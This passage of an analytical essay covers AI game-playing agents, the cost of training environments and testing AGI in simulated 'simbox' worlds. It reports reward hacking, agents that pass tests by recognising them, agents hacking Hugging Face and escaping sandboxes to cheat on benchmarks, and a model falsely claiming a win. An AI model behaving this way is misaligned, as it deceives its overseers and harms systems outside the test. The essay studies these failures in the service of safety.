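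Buyers of environments include the leading labs and smaller companies that train their own models, such as Cursor. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies to develop ChatGPT Agent. Labs have also begun to build more of their own environments, partly to avoid the sellers' margins and to keep their training plans secret. Investors still see room for more sellers. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported in July that Bespoke Labs' backers included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

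Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. That is small compared with the cost of computing. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

The price list also shows that tasks can cost more than the world they take place in. A $20,000 website that supports 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each, while the tasks themselves start at $200 each. At that price, the 3.4 million tasks that each final XLand agent trained on would have cost $680 million. DeepMind avoided this expense because one formula could grade every task by checking relations such as "near" and "holding". Nobody has a similar formula for judging a legal memo or for telling whether a player is making progress in an unfamiliar role-playing game.

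### Whether cheap tasks are a false economy

Some sellers argue that labs should pay more for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the cost of the agent. They expected that within a year a model would write about 500,000 tokens in one attempt at a task. Training compares many attempts at the same task, and they assumed 64, as in the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, one task would cost

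500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

in computing for each training run. If a lab reuses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Spending $100 on a task that will consume $2,400 of computing would be like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari, they argue. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from tasks that a program generates in bulk.

The assumed token price is still reasonable. Google now charges $15 and $20 per million tokens for its two strongest Gemini 4 models, so a run would cost $480 to $640. However, the list price overstates a lab's own cost unless the lab could have sold the same computing to customers.

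The larger gap in the argument is the link between price and quality. With $2,400 of computing included, a $2,000 task costs $4,400 and a $100 task costs $2,500, so the expensive task is the better buy if it teaches the model at least about 1.8 times as much. This is a modest requirement, but Erdil and colleagues offer no experiment to show that expensive tasks meet it. They also have an interest in the answer, since their company, Mechanize, builds environments. Barber and Denain found prices mostly below the predicted few thousand dollars, though the year had not yet ended.

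Their advice fits large language models much better than it fits agents like the one in Kinetix. A lab should choose its tasks carefully when each step takes a lot of compute, but when steps take almost none, it can generate millions of poor tasks and discard most of them. A shortage of good handmade tasks would therefore slow the pretrained route more than the XLand route, at least for skills that must be learned through practice.

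### What flawed graders cost

Spending more on a task doesn't guarantee that it will be a good one. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the code that the designers forgot to remove. Training then reinforces the habit of looking for the answer, and the lab, which has already paid for the task and the computing, may have to pay again to correct it. One founder said that making a grader robust took "many many iterations".

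Virtual environments can also be faulty. One lab researcher complained that many sellers use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. An agent may learn to work around a bug that the real website doesn't have.

Difficulty creates a further cost. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, the comparison between them teaches the model nothing, for the same reason that *p*(1 − *p*) is zero at both ends in Kinetix. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is

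1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%,

so even a task that meets this standard will often waste a whole group of attempts. At the other end, a lab might retire a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore wear out as models improve, and labs have to keep buying harder ones.

The sellers can't easily expand to meet this demand. According to Barber and Denain, supervising the experts who write tasks is a bigger problem than finding them, and it includes making sure they don't have a language model do the work. Forecasters who assume that environments will grow as quickly as computing power should allow for this difficulty, because careful supervision is harder to buy in bulk than chips.

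Games avoid part of the problem when they have a clear winner or a score. For open-ended games, using a judge like SIMA 2's takes much less work than writing a grader by hand for each task, but the agent can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Paying for skill that does not transfer

Practice in a virtual environment saves money only if the skill carries over to where the agent will use it. Suppose a step on a real robot costs a thousand times as much as a simulated one, and a robot needs a million real steps to learn a job. A hundred million simulated steps would cost as much as 100,000 real ones, so the simulation saves money if it replaces more than a tenth of the real practice. If nothing transfers, the robot still needs all million real steps, and training costs 10% more than it would have without the simulator.

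Matthews and colleagues consider billions of steps impractical in the real world and suggest three ways to benefit from simulation anyway. Researchers could use it to discover better learning algorithms, which might then need less real experience. They could also train agents inside learned world models, or train them in simulation and then finish training them on the real task. Kinetix doesn't test any of these on a robot, and its two-dimensional worlds weren't designed for that.

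Forecasts about virtual worlds can ignore the difficulty of transferring skills to the real world, but they have to account for the extra training an agent needs in a new game. NitroGen needed 30 hours of recordings from a game before its earlier training showed a benefit there, and SIMA 2 needed repeated rounds of practice in *ASKA*. A company that wants to master one game can pay for this. If a forecast allows the agent only as much play as a person gets, the extra practice is ruled out even if it costs little. The agent then has to get all its cheap experience in other worlds, before it sees the game used to judge the forecast.

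## Whether virtual environments are safer to test in

Mistakes in a virtual world do little harm. When the XLand agent threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, it broke nothing, but a robot doing the same could injure someone. Researchers can also pause a simulated run to examine the agent, restart it from the same moment with one thing changed, and compare several designs before releasing any of them. If such tests are safe, developers can try new designs quickly, which is a reason to expect general-purpose agents sooner.

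Repetition may be the biggest advantage, because the worst failures can be rare. Suppose an agent fails dangerously with probability *p* in each independent run. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Few laboratories could repeat a test a thousand times with a robot or with real customers. But the 0.3% applies only to situations like those in the test, and critics of simulated testing mostly doubt that an agent will behave the same way elsewhere.

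### Raising agents in a closed world

Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed testing AGI in simulated worlds in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He pointed out that engineers already rely on simulations for cars and nuclear weapons, and thought AGI was probably more dangerous than either. He would use these worlds, which he calls simboxes, to measure an agent's intelligence and alignment. He defines alignment as how far an agent steers the world in the direction other agents would choose if they could.

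The proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Designers build a world without modern technology. The simplest could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones might resemble *Minecraft* or a realistic fantasy kingdom. Magic takes the place of technology, so agents can discover something as destructive as a nuclear weapon without learning what a computer is.
2. Agents grow up in this world knowing nothing about ours. At first they seek their own empowerment, which roughly means having many options in the future, because this drives them to learn. Along the way they learn to predict what other agents want.
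3. As an agent matures, its design connects those predictions to its own goals, so that it starts to value the empowerment of others. If this happens too early, the agent may learn poorly. If it happens too late, the result may be a powerful and selfish agent.
4. The designers steer agents into situations where their choices matter a great deal to others. Panels of people score what the agents do, and simple AI models learn to predict the scores so that testing can expand.
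5. Developers improve the best designs and test them again in more demanding worlds. Once a design has passed, they use it to train a new agent for the real world.

In the most demanding test, one agent wins enough magical power to rule its world. It can keep that power and leave everyone else worse off, or give up its own life to revive the other agents and empower them permanently. Cannell also suggests showing the losing agents several worlds, each with a different winner, and asking which they would rather live in.

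The agents never learn that anyone is judging them, and the scores play no part in their training. They therefore can't learn to please the judges, as a model trained with a flawed grader might. The judges could also read an agent's record of its thoughts, though Cannell accepts that examining every important decision this way may be too expensive.

If the proposal worked, it would undermine the claim that mistakes in a simulation harm nobody, because agents that grow up, cooperate and die might matter morally. Cannell suggests avoiding or faking their pain where possible, and archiving those of moral worth so that someone can revive them later. He estimated that a compressed human-sized mind would need roughly 10 terabytes, which would cost about $100 a year to store. Few people would have the same moral concern about an agent that moves coloured shapes in Kinetix.

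### Why Cannell thought AGI was near and the tests affordable

Cannell expected AGI "most likely this decade". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, states the forecast more precisely in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), as a 75% chance by 2032.

The forecast relies on a comparison with the brain. Cannell estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ operations a second, within a factor of ten of a single high-end chip in 2022. He thought researchers had plenty of ideas for new algorithms but mostly lacked the hardware to test them. He expected that once many groups could afford enough computing power, one of them would find an algorithm that worked.

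Memory was the main constraint, because storing a brain's connections would take hundreds of times more memory than one chip had. Cannell therefore expected early AGI to need 100 to 1,000 chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents if they shared most of their memory, so a developer who could afford the chips for one agent could run a small society of them.

He also argued that closed testing would add little to the bill, since most of the money goes on the experiments needed to find a good design. If that takes *N* training runs, a developer can do all of them in closed worlds and then train one more agent for the real world, making *N* + 1 runs in total. In an online discussion of the proposal, Cannell estimated the size of the extra run as

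10¹⁶ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁵ operations,

enough for about 30 years of experience. He put the cost at less than $10 million with the chips of the time.

Byrnes agreed that existing chips could probably run AGI but doubted that the necessary ideas would come easily. His example was belief propagation, a method for reasoning about probabilities that Judea Pearl published in 1982, though Byrnes knew of no reason why someone couldn't have published it in 1962. He guessed that AGI would take 5 to 30 years of algorithmic advances and another 5 to 10 years to get working, which from 2022 gives a range of 2032 to 2062. He admitted that this was not much better than wild guessing.

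Cannell's forecast has six years left. It implies at least a 75% chance of a general game-playing agent by 2032, if his AGI could learn any game. However, he expected AGI to come from a different approach than the one most developers have taken. He thought transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were unlikely to reach AGI in their 2022 form, and he expected only limited gains from letting a model read its own notes as it worked. Much of the progress since then has come from models that reason this way. If they reach AGI by 2032, Cannell will have been right about the date, but his test won't suit those agents.

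### Whether good behaviour would carry over

A commenter in the same discussion supported sandbox tests but worried that an agent might behave well in the sandbox while a second agent, trained with the same code in the real world, behaved dangerously. This is a serious problem because the proposal tests a design, but developers then release a new agent trained in a different environment. Cannell himself holds that the training environment shapes a mind more than its architecture does, so an agent trained on the internet could turn out very differently from one trained in a fantasy kingdom, even with identical code.

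Cannell's answer was to vary the test worlds widely enough to cover the situations an agent might meet in the real world. The agents would learn to serve the goals of any other agents they encountered, so they would not need to have met humans. He also thought that a simulation of altruism, unlike one of a nuclear weapon, would not need accurate physics.

The commenter doubted that an agent could reliably tell whom to serve. A simple animatronic robot can seem alive, and an AGI would be mistaken to devote itself to empowering such robots. Cannell replied that people also feel sympathy for animals and imaginary beings, which he took as a sign that human altruism comes from a very general mechanism. His reply supports his claim that altruism can extend to unfamiliar beings, but leaves open how an agent would avoid extending it to the wrong ones.

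The blogger Peter McCluskey wrote in *LOVE in a simbox* (2022) that a village of simulated agents would probably expose many kinds of psychopathy, but that developers would need a larger society to learn how an agent treats outsiders. He added that an agent might be less ambitious in a world with few resources than in ours. He still considered the simulations valuable, and was more doubtful about Cannell's plan for making the agents altruistic.

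Another commenter pointed out that an AGI might improve its own learning algorithm. Developers can't simulate the effect of an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Cannell suggested upgrading agents mid-run, perhaps through a magic potion, whenever researchers found a better algorithm. This would show how an agent handles a sudden gain in ability, but only one that developers already know how to produce.

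The XLand results give some reason to side with the critics, since the agents handled many new tasks but never managed to cross a chasm. Altruism may generalise better than skill, but Cannell offers no experiment showing this. Until someone runs one, it is safer to assume that good behaviour, like skill, will be reliable only in situations similar to those tested.

The objection is much weaker for an agent that only plays games. Developers can test the agent in the same games it will play, under the same conditions, so the test results don't have to generalize far. The objection applies fully if a company later uses that agent to control a robot or do office work.

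### Agents that know too much

Cannell's tests require agents that don't know what a simulation is. Cannell argues that they could not work this out through intelligence alone. A genius born in a village in 400 BCE might at best have become a philosopher like Plato, and would not have discovered how computers work. An agent whose senses had developed in a cartoon world would find our world as hard to picture as we find four spatial dimensions.

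But he concedes that a somewhat superhuman AGI that had absorbed much of the internet might be hard to contain, and that its awareness of simulations could spoil the test. He advised developers not to try. Most leading agents of 2026 have been trained on internet text, including SIMA 2, which uses Gemini. His plan fits agents that learn without human text, such as DeepMind's XLand agents and the system that David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to build.

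Developers could train agents without the internet, but they would lose the most efficient source of knowledge. Human writing condenses what people have discovered over thousands of years, and one commenter argued that training without it would be "horribly compute inefficient". The same commenter noted that nobody had yet built simulated agents that learned a language from scratch.

Cannell replied that researchers had hardly tried. He imagined raising an agent among adults who talk to it, with perhaps a thousand volunteers contributing a couple of weeks each. At 40 hours a week, they would produce 80,000 hours of conversation, or about nine years of continuous talk. This is feasible if the agent learns as efficiently as a child.

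Today's models learn far less efficiently than Cannell's plan requires. He calculated that GPT-3's training text amounted to about 5,000 years of human experience, while he expected AGI to need about 20 years' worth, or about 250 times less. In the discussion he cited VPT, an OpenAI agent that learned to play *Minecraft* from roughly ten years of experience. But VPT learned largely from online videos of people playing, so it is a poor example of learning without human data.

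This changes the estimate of *N* + 1 runs, which assumes that a run in a closed world costs no more than one that uses human data. If it costs *r* times as much, the total becomes

*rN* + 1.

If a developer ran 20 experiments and closed runs cost ten times as much as ordinary ones, it would pay for the equivalent of 201 ordinary runs instead of 20. McCluskey expected the approach to fail by default, either because computing costs would make it uncompetitive or because developers would release agents after too little testing.

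Competition makes the extra cost harder to accept. A commenter asked what would stop another company from building AGI without a sandbox a year later. Cannell hoped that the first company with an aligned AGI would quickly pull ahead, and that rivals could share test worlds while keeping their designs secret. But if closed training is much more expensive, a company that uses it is unlikely to be first.

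### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that suspects a test may behave well only until the test is over. Suppose that before the test the chance that an agent is trustworthy is *h*, and that a trustworthy agent always passes. If an untrustworthy one passes with probability *d*, the chance that an agent is trustworthy once it has passed is

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*d*).

With *h* = 50%, a pass raises the chance that the agent is trustworthy to 91% if untrustworthy agents pass 10% of the time, but only to 53% if they recognise the test and pass 90% of the time. Repeating the test helps less than the earlier calculation suggests, because an agent that recognises one run will probably recognise the next, and could pass a thousand runs for that reason alone.

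Cannell worried that even agents that had never heard of computers might act kindly because they believed a god would reward them after death. The judges then couldn't tell whether the agents were altruistic. He wanted designers to create worlds whose religions didn't judge altruism, and cited Confucianism and Greek philosophy as signs that such beliefs can take hold. McCluskey thought this showed that Cannell expected AIs to be too much like people. He also doubted that anyone could afford to simulate a population large enough for such religions to develop.

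McCluskey thought an agent would have trouble detecting a simulation from small inaccuracies. For example, it couldn't tell a fake stock market from a real one without experience of real ones. He was more concerned about an agent that tried to build a planet-sized computer, because the simulation couldn't supply the computing power and the developers would probably have to end the run before the agent noticed. He was fairly confident that researchers could keep an AGI from breaking out if that were their top priority, and moderately worried about what would happen if they had to weigh containment against other goals.

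These precautions have little effect on a model that has read about AI evaluations. Developers can instead make a test resemble ordinary work by letting the model use real websites and tools. This makes the test harder to recognise, but the model's mistakes can then affect people outside the test.

### Closed worlds and connected tests

A recent break-in shows how much safety depends on these outside connections. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a coordinated attack that lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI initially said the agents did this to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

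If these agents broke in because of the benchmark, then a test can itself create a danger, because giving agents a score to pursue can make them behave worse. Critics mostly fear that agents that recognise a test will behave better than they otherwise would and so hide a problem.

The break-in shows that developers can't assume a test environment is closed. It is not evidence against testing in a fully closed world, since the agents could reach systems outside the test. According to The Decoder, METR noted that Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such cases and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

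The safety of a virtual environment depends mainly on what an agent's actions can affect. An agent in Kinetix controls only motors and thrusters, so it has almost no way to reach a website. Lumine 2 uses a keyboard and mouse, so its isolation depends on the computer and the game. When it played *World of Warcraft*, it shared an online world with real people, where a mistake could at least disrupt another player's game. An agent that writes programs can do much more, so it matters that the Gemini agents that beat *Minecraft* worked inside a sandbox.

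Safety precautions are unlikely to delay general game-playing agents by much. Developers can run many games on computers with no internet connection, and the agent still has nearly everything it needs to learn to play. Agents meant for office work and web browsing lose more when they are kept offline, because their developers have to replace real websites with copies and then check that skills learned on the copies work on the real sites.

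## Whether the agents of 2026 meet the forecasters' criteria

Each of the best-known game runs of 2026 meets some of the forecasters' conditions and misses others. A team of agents finished *Minecraft*, but the agents read text instead of looking at the screen. Another agent finished *Portal*, but the game paused whenever the model was thinking. Some of these gaps are real limits on what agents can do. Others come from wording that made sense when forecasters chose it but fits poorly with agents built on pretrained models.

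### What the open questions ask

The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI", which Anthony wrote in 2020, requires a single system that can do four things:

1. Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
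3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, with the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", meaning that it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or describe what it is doing in the game. This rules out four specialist programs that share one interface.

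Between late October 2025 and March 2026, the median forecast for such a system moved from October 2027 to April 2028, so the expected wait stayed at about two years while the models kept improving.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores underground rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. Points are so rare that an agent pressing random buttons almost never earns any. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so the 100-hour limit equals 21.6 million frames. Atari researchers usually train an agent for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours. The limit therefore excluded most of the agents of 2020, even if they could eventually master the game.

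Another Metaculus question cuts the learning time to 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. In August 2025, its 61 forecasters had a median of 28 February 2026, with quartiles at 27 March 2025 and 27 June 2027. The median date has passed, but that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong. Linear interpolation between the median and the upper quartile gives about a 64% chance that an agent would meet this criterion by early December 2026.

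The Metaculus question on winning *Portal 2* at the first attempt has far fewer forecasters. In February 2025, the median of seventeen forecasts was September 2028 and the lower quartile was November 2026. With eighteen forecasters, the median was July 2029. One or two people can move the median of such a small group by months, so it is a rough guide at best.

The strictest question about games, which the blogger Scott Alexander created on Manifold, is whether an AI in 2028 will be able to play a wide variety of computer games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. Programmers may spend days, but not months, connecting it to each game. Without practice, the AI must match an equally unpractised amateur in more than half of the games, and it must improve at least about a tenth as fast as the amateur. Alexander notes that such an amateur may play very badly.

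The price fell from 65% in January 2025 to 47% in April 2026, although game-playing agents improved a great deal over that period. This was perhaps because the deadline was nearer and the conditions were just as demanding. One trader described an AI that could meet them, in real time and without training, as "essentially the strong form of AGI".

### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

In October, Faldor and colleagues reported that four agents running Gemini 4 Argon had beaten *Minecraft* by defeating the Ender Dragon. The agents started with nothing in a randomly generated world and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The median human player takes 45 hours to finish the game. The agents finished sooner, but their combined playing time was 109 hours.

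Each agent played by writing short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets code walk a character to a point, dig a block or attack a monster. Mineflayer sent back a text description of the result, but no images, and the agent wrote its next program. The four agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and their characters died 605 times. The model calls cost about $520 at list prices, or $1,040 once Google's introductory discount ends.

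Mineflayer gave the agents a lot of help. Through it, they could read exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, including blocks behind solid rock, as well as the dragon's internal state. A plugin planned their routes. The game was set to Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a character. But the researchers added no strategy, no tools of their own and no scouted map. The agents had web search, though their programs and chat show no sign that they used it.

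Within these limits, the agents solved some problems in ways that few people would. Players find the stronghold that contains the dragon's portal by throwing an item called an Eye of Ender and following it. One agent threw two from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where their paths would cross. The calculated point was 43 metres from the portal room, which was more than a kilometre away.

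The fight with the dragon went less well. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a lot about *Minecraft* in training, and most guides to the fight explain that crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon. Yet the team spent about eight hours in or near the dragon's world before one agent pointed out the crystals and worked out how to reach them. Prior knowledge of a game is evidently less useful if the agent doesn't recall it at the right moment. It is still a major advantage, and Faldor and colleagues say their run doesn't test whether an agent can play a game it has never seen.

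They also describe a single run, the first they launched. One win in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as low as 5%. The win is less likely to have been a fluke because two hobby projects had reported killing the dragon a few weeks earlier. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 high-level *Minecraft* tools on Normal difficulty. The other played a fixed world, popular with speedrunners, on the setting that removes most monsters.

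### Pokémon in months, then in days

Once Claude began to make progress in Pokémon, it improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, according to Ajeya Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten *FireRed*, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

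The harness also affects performance here. Claude Plays Pokémon, the public project in which Claude models attempt these games, gives them tools made for Pokémon, including one that finds a path across the map. Slow play is also less of a problem in Pokémon because battles wait for the player to choose. A player who loses a battle loses only some money and has to walk back.

Cotra, who counted the wins towards a forecast made in January, thinks the fairest comparison with a child is the amount of computing each needs. On Cotra's figures, a ten-year-old's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a leading model about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token. Over 50 hours the child's brain would perform

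10¹⁵ × 180,000 seconds = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations,

which is as much as the model uses on 450 million tokens. If Fable processed fewer than that, it learned the game with less computing than a child would.

This comparison doesn't account for prior knowledge. People have discussed the game online for decades, so Fable was probably trained on many walkthroughs, while few children have read that many. The comparison is therefore more informative about the cost of running an agent than about how well it would learn something new.

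### Portal with the clock stopped

In early September, an enthusiast who goes by CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through all of *Portal*, a puzzle game in which the player shoots linked doorways onto walls and floors. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, Astra made 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered them.

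The harness used a modified version of SourcePauseTool to pause the game while Astra chose its next moves. At each pause, Astra received a screenshot and its character's position, reasoned with no time limit, and sent a sequence of inputs. The game then ran just long enough to carry them out. The recordings last about 24 hours, while a version without the pauses lasts about two.

An agent would need to be about twelve times faster to play *Portal* equally well in real time. Some puzzles require the player to place a doorway while falling, and the pauses removed that difficulty. But Astra still had to understand a 3D space from pictures and plan a way through it, which is what makes *Portal* hard for most people.

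The Metaculus question is about the sequel, *Portal 2*, so the win doesn't settle it. *Portal 2* is considerably longer and adds devices such as bridges of light and gels that make the player bounce. If it took three times as many calls, a run would cost about $1,700, which many laboratories and some enthusiasts could afford. A model that can finish the first game with pauses can probably finish the second the same way, possibly well before 2028. However, the web is full of solutions to both games, so "first run" will mean less for such a model than for a person who has never heard of the game.

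CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark. They also recalled that in 2016 OpenAI set a goal of solving "a wide variety of games using a single agent". Astra is a single agent, but the run covered only *Portal*, and somebody first had to adapt a tool to the game.

### Agents that choose their own games

In each of these wins, people had picked one famous game and connected a model to it. The AI Village, a project that gives AI agents ordinary computers and a shared chat room, ran a test closer to the forecasters' idea of generality. Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that the organisers told seven agents, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, to complete as many games as possible in a week of three-hour days. The agents did not win any.

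Most of the failures had little to do with strategy. GPT-5 spent the week on *Minesweeper* but did not see the board accurately. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won a tile-matching game in which it had not matched any pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and gave up on most of them, usually because it had clicked in the wrong place and concluded that the game was broken. It lost *Tetris* almost immediately because it could act only every few seconds. OpenAI's o3 spent nearly all its time looking for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist.

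These were models from 2025. The organisers repeated the experiment in June 2026 with newer ones and told them to play through the screen, without writing code to solve the games. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 won twelve times in four days. Its wins included *Colossal Cave Adventure*, with all 350 points, sudoku, backgammon and cribbage. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the chess program Stockfish at its fourth level. This account calls for some caution because a Claude model wrote it, AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes, and agents in the earlier contest readily announced victories.

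The improvement from zero to twelve is still large, but it came in text-based, card and turn-based games, many of them decades old. The organisers had advised the agents to avoid anything that depended on timing, because each action produces one screenshot and the agent has to wait for it before acting again. Progress was also very uneven. GPT-5.1 spent all four days looking for the stairs on the first floor of the dungeon game *Hack*.

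### What happened to ARC-AGI-3

An agent that does well at an old game may be remembering it rather than learning it. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using new puzzle games, all of which people can solve. Zeng and colleagues explain that the agent receives only a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. It has to work out which cells form objects, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

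When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.51%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July, before GPT-6 Astra's much higher scores in September. By 4 December, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. The latest scores again differ widely between harnesses:

| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
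|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Some critics attributed the score to the harness. Constantin (2026) made that argument in September in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and noted that ARC Prize had revised five of its metrics after the launch. The harness does affect scores. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning between moves and one that condenses older material when the context fills up. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

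But neither setting contains any information about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago while playing, so a harness that erases a model's earlier thinking makes the comparison with people less fair. The models improved too. The best score on ARC Prize's own harness rose from 7.78% in July to 81.2% in December. The higher figures are the better guide for a forecast about "an AI", because developers normally use these models with their memory switched on.

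Other harnesses do give extra help. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what it has observed, and use it to plan. The harness reached about 99% on the public games with two Claude models, but it used a stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. A forecast that rules out practice would presumably also rule out a second attempt by a different model.

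Cost is a smaller obstacle than the early prices suggested. ARC Prize paid $26,098 to test GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and $48,090 at its medium setting. The highest setting cost less because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned longer. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition with one graphics card, nine hours and no internet connection. The agent, which uses a compressed open model, tries short sequences of actions, writes confirmed rules and rejected guesses into files, and consults them later. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so the agent learned each one from its own notes.

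ARC-AGI-3 is therefore the best evidence that a 2026 agent can learn an unfamiliar game without practice, though the game is only a turn-based puzzle. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI claims, called the September result impressive but no proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robustly the model can build symbolic models of a world. We can't answer that from the other runs of 2026, because they all took place in games the models had read about.

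### Less familiar games

Researchers have started to build tests between these two extremes, using real games that few people have written about. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues) pairs three famous games with obscure open-source relatives, such as *Super Mario Brothers* with *SuperTux* and *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*. The aim is to finish as fast as possible, so the test can distinguish between agents even when all of them finish.

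In live play, only three models earned the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. Claude Opus 5 was the fastest, at 160,021 frames, or about 44 minutes of game time. The human record is about 11 minutes, but a record holder has practised for years. Opus 5 may well have been faster than a child playing for the first time, so its result is compatible with amateur skill.

A second experiment gives more reason to doubt forecasts that agents will improve as they play. Eleven agents tried to speed up the first level of *SuperTux* by editing a list of button presses, replaying it and checking how long it took. When they started from another model's slow run of 9,498 frames, the best result was 8,412. Eight of the agents could also find a route from scratch, and all eight then finished in 2,405 frames or fewer. The agents could find much faster routes but rarely looked for one when they already had a route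 that worked, a mistake that a human beginner can also make but probably wouldn't keep making for 200 attempts.

Results from the newer card game *Slay the Spire 2* give a similar impression. According to Planned Obsolescence, agents with a harness designed for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. AI GameStore's set of small human games is still the closest match to Manifold's criteria, and every model tested on it scored far below people. But that test predates GPT-6 Astra, and a current model would probably do much better.

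### The runs against the criteria

Five conditions come up repeatedly in the forecasting questions or in arguments about them. The table applies them to the main runs. The row for Lumine 2 covers only the games it was not trained on.

| Run | Real time | Pixels only | No practice | Unseen game | One unified system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, *Minecraft* | Yes, through programs | No, text | Yes | No | Yes, in four copies |
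| Claude Opus 4.7, *Pokémon Red* | Game rarely requires it | No, extra tools | Unclear | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, *Portal* | No, game paused | Almost; also position | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI Village | No, slow games | Mostly; some text | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | No, turn-based | No, grid of colours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lumine 2, new games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unproven outside games |

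Of the agents in the table, Lumine 2 comes closest to meeting the forecasters' criteria, but the table doesn't show how well each agent played. Lumine 2 made progress for hours in new games, though it may have played well below an amateur's standard. GPT-6.2 Astra clearly plays at a human level in games that give it unlimited time to think.

The main condition that agents still fail is therefore to learn an unfamiliar game about as fast as a person does while the game keeps running. Large models can learn that fast, and small ones such as Lumine 2 can react in real time, but agents don't yet do both. The *Minecraft* team worked around its model's slowness by writing programs that acted while the model was busy. Even so, each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, and monsters caused most of the 605 deaths.

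That solution also depends on tools that a randomly selected game won't have. Volunteers spent years developing Mineflayer, and SourcePauseTool exists because people speedrun *Portal* and related games. Manifold's question allows programmers a few days, which for most games on Steam is only enough time to connect a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The agent would then be in the same position as those in the AI Village.

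A handful of demonstrations could not settle the Manifold question. Suppose a judge picked 20 games at random and the agent reached amateur level in 12. An agent whose true success rate was exactly 50% would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. Even with 100 games, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so traders would still dispute the result for an agent near the threshold.

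### Arguments about wording

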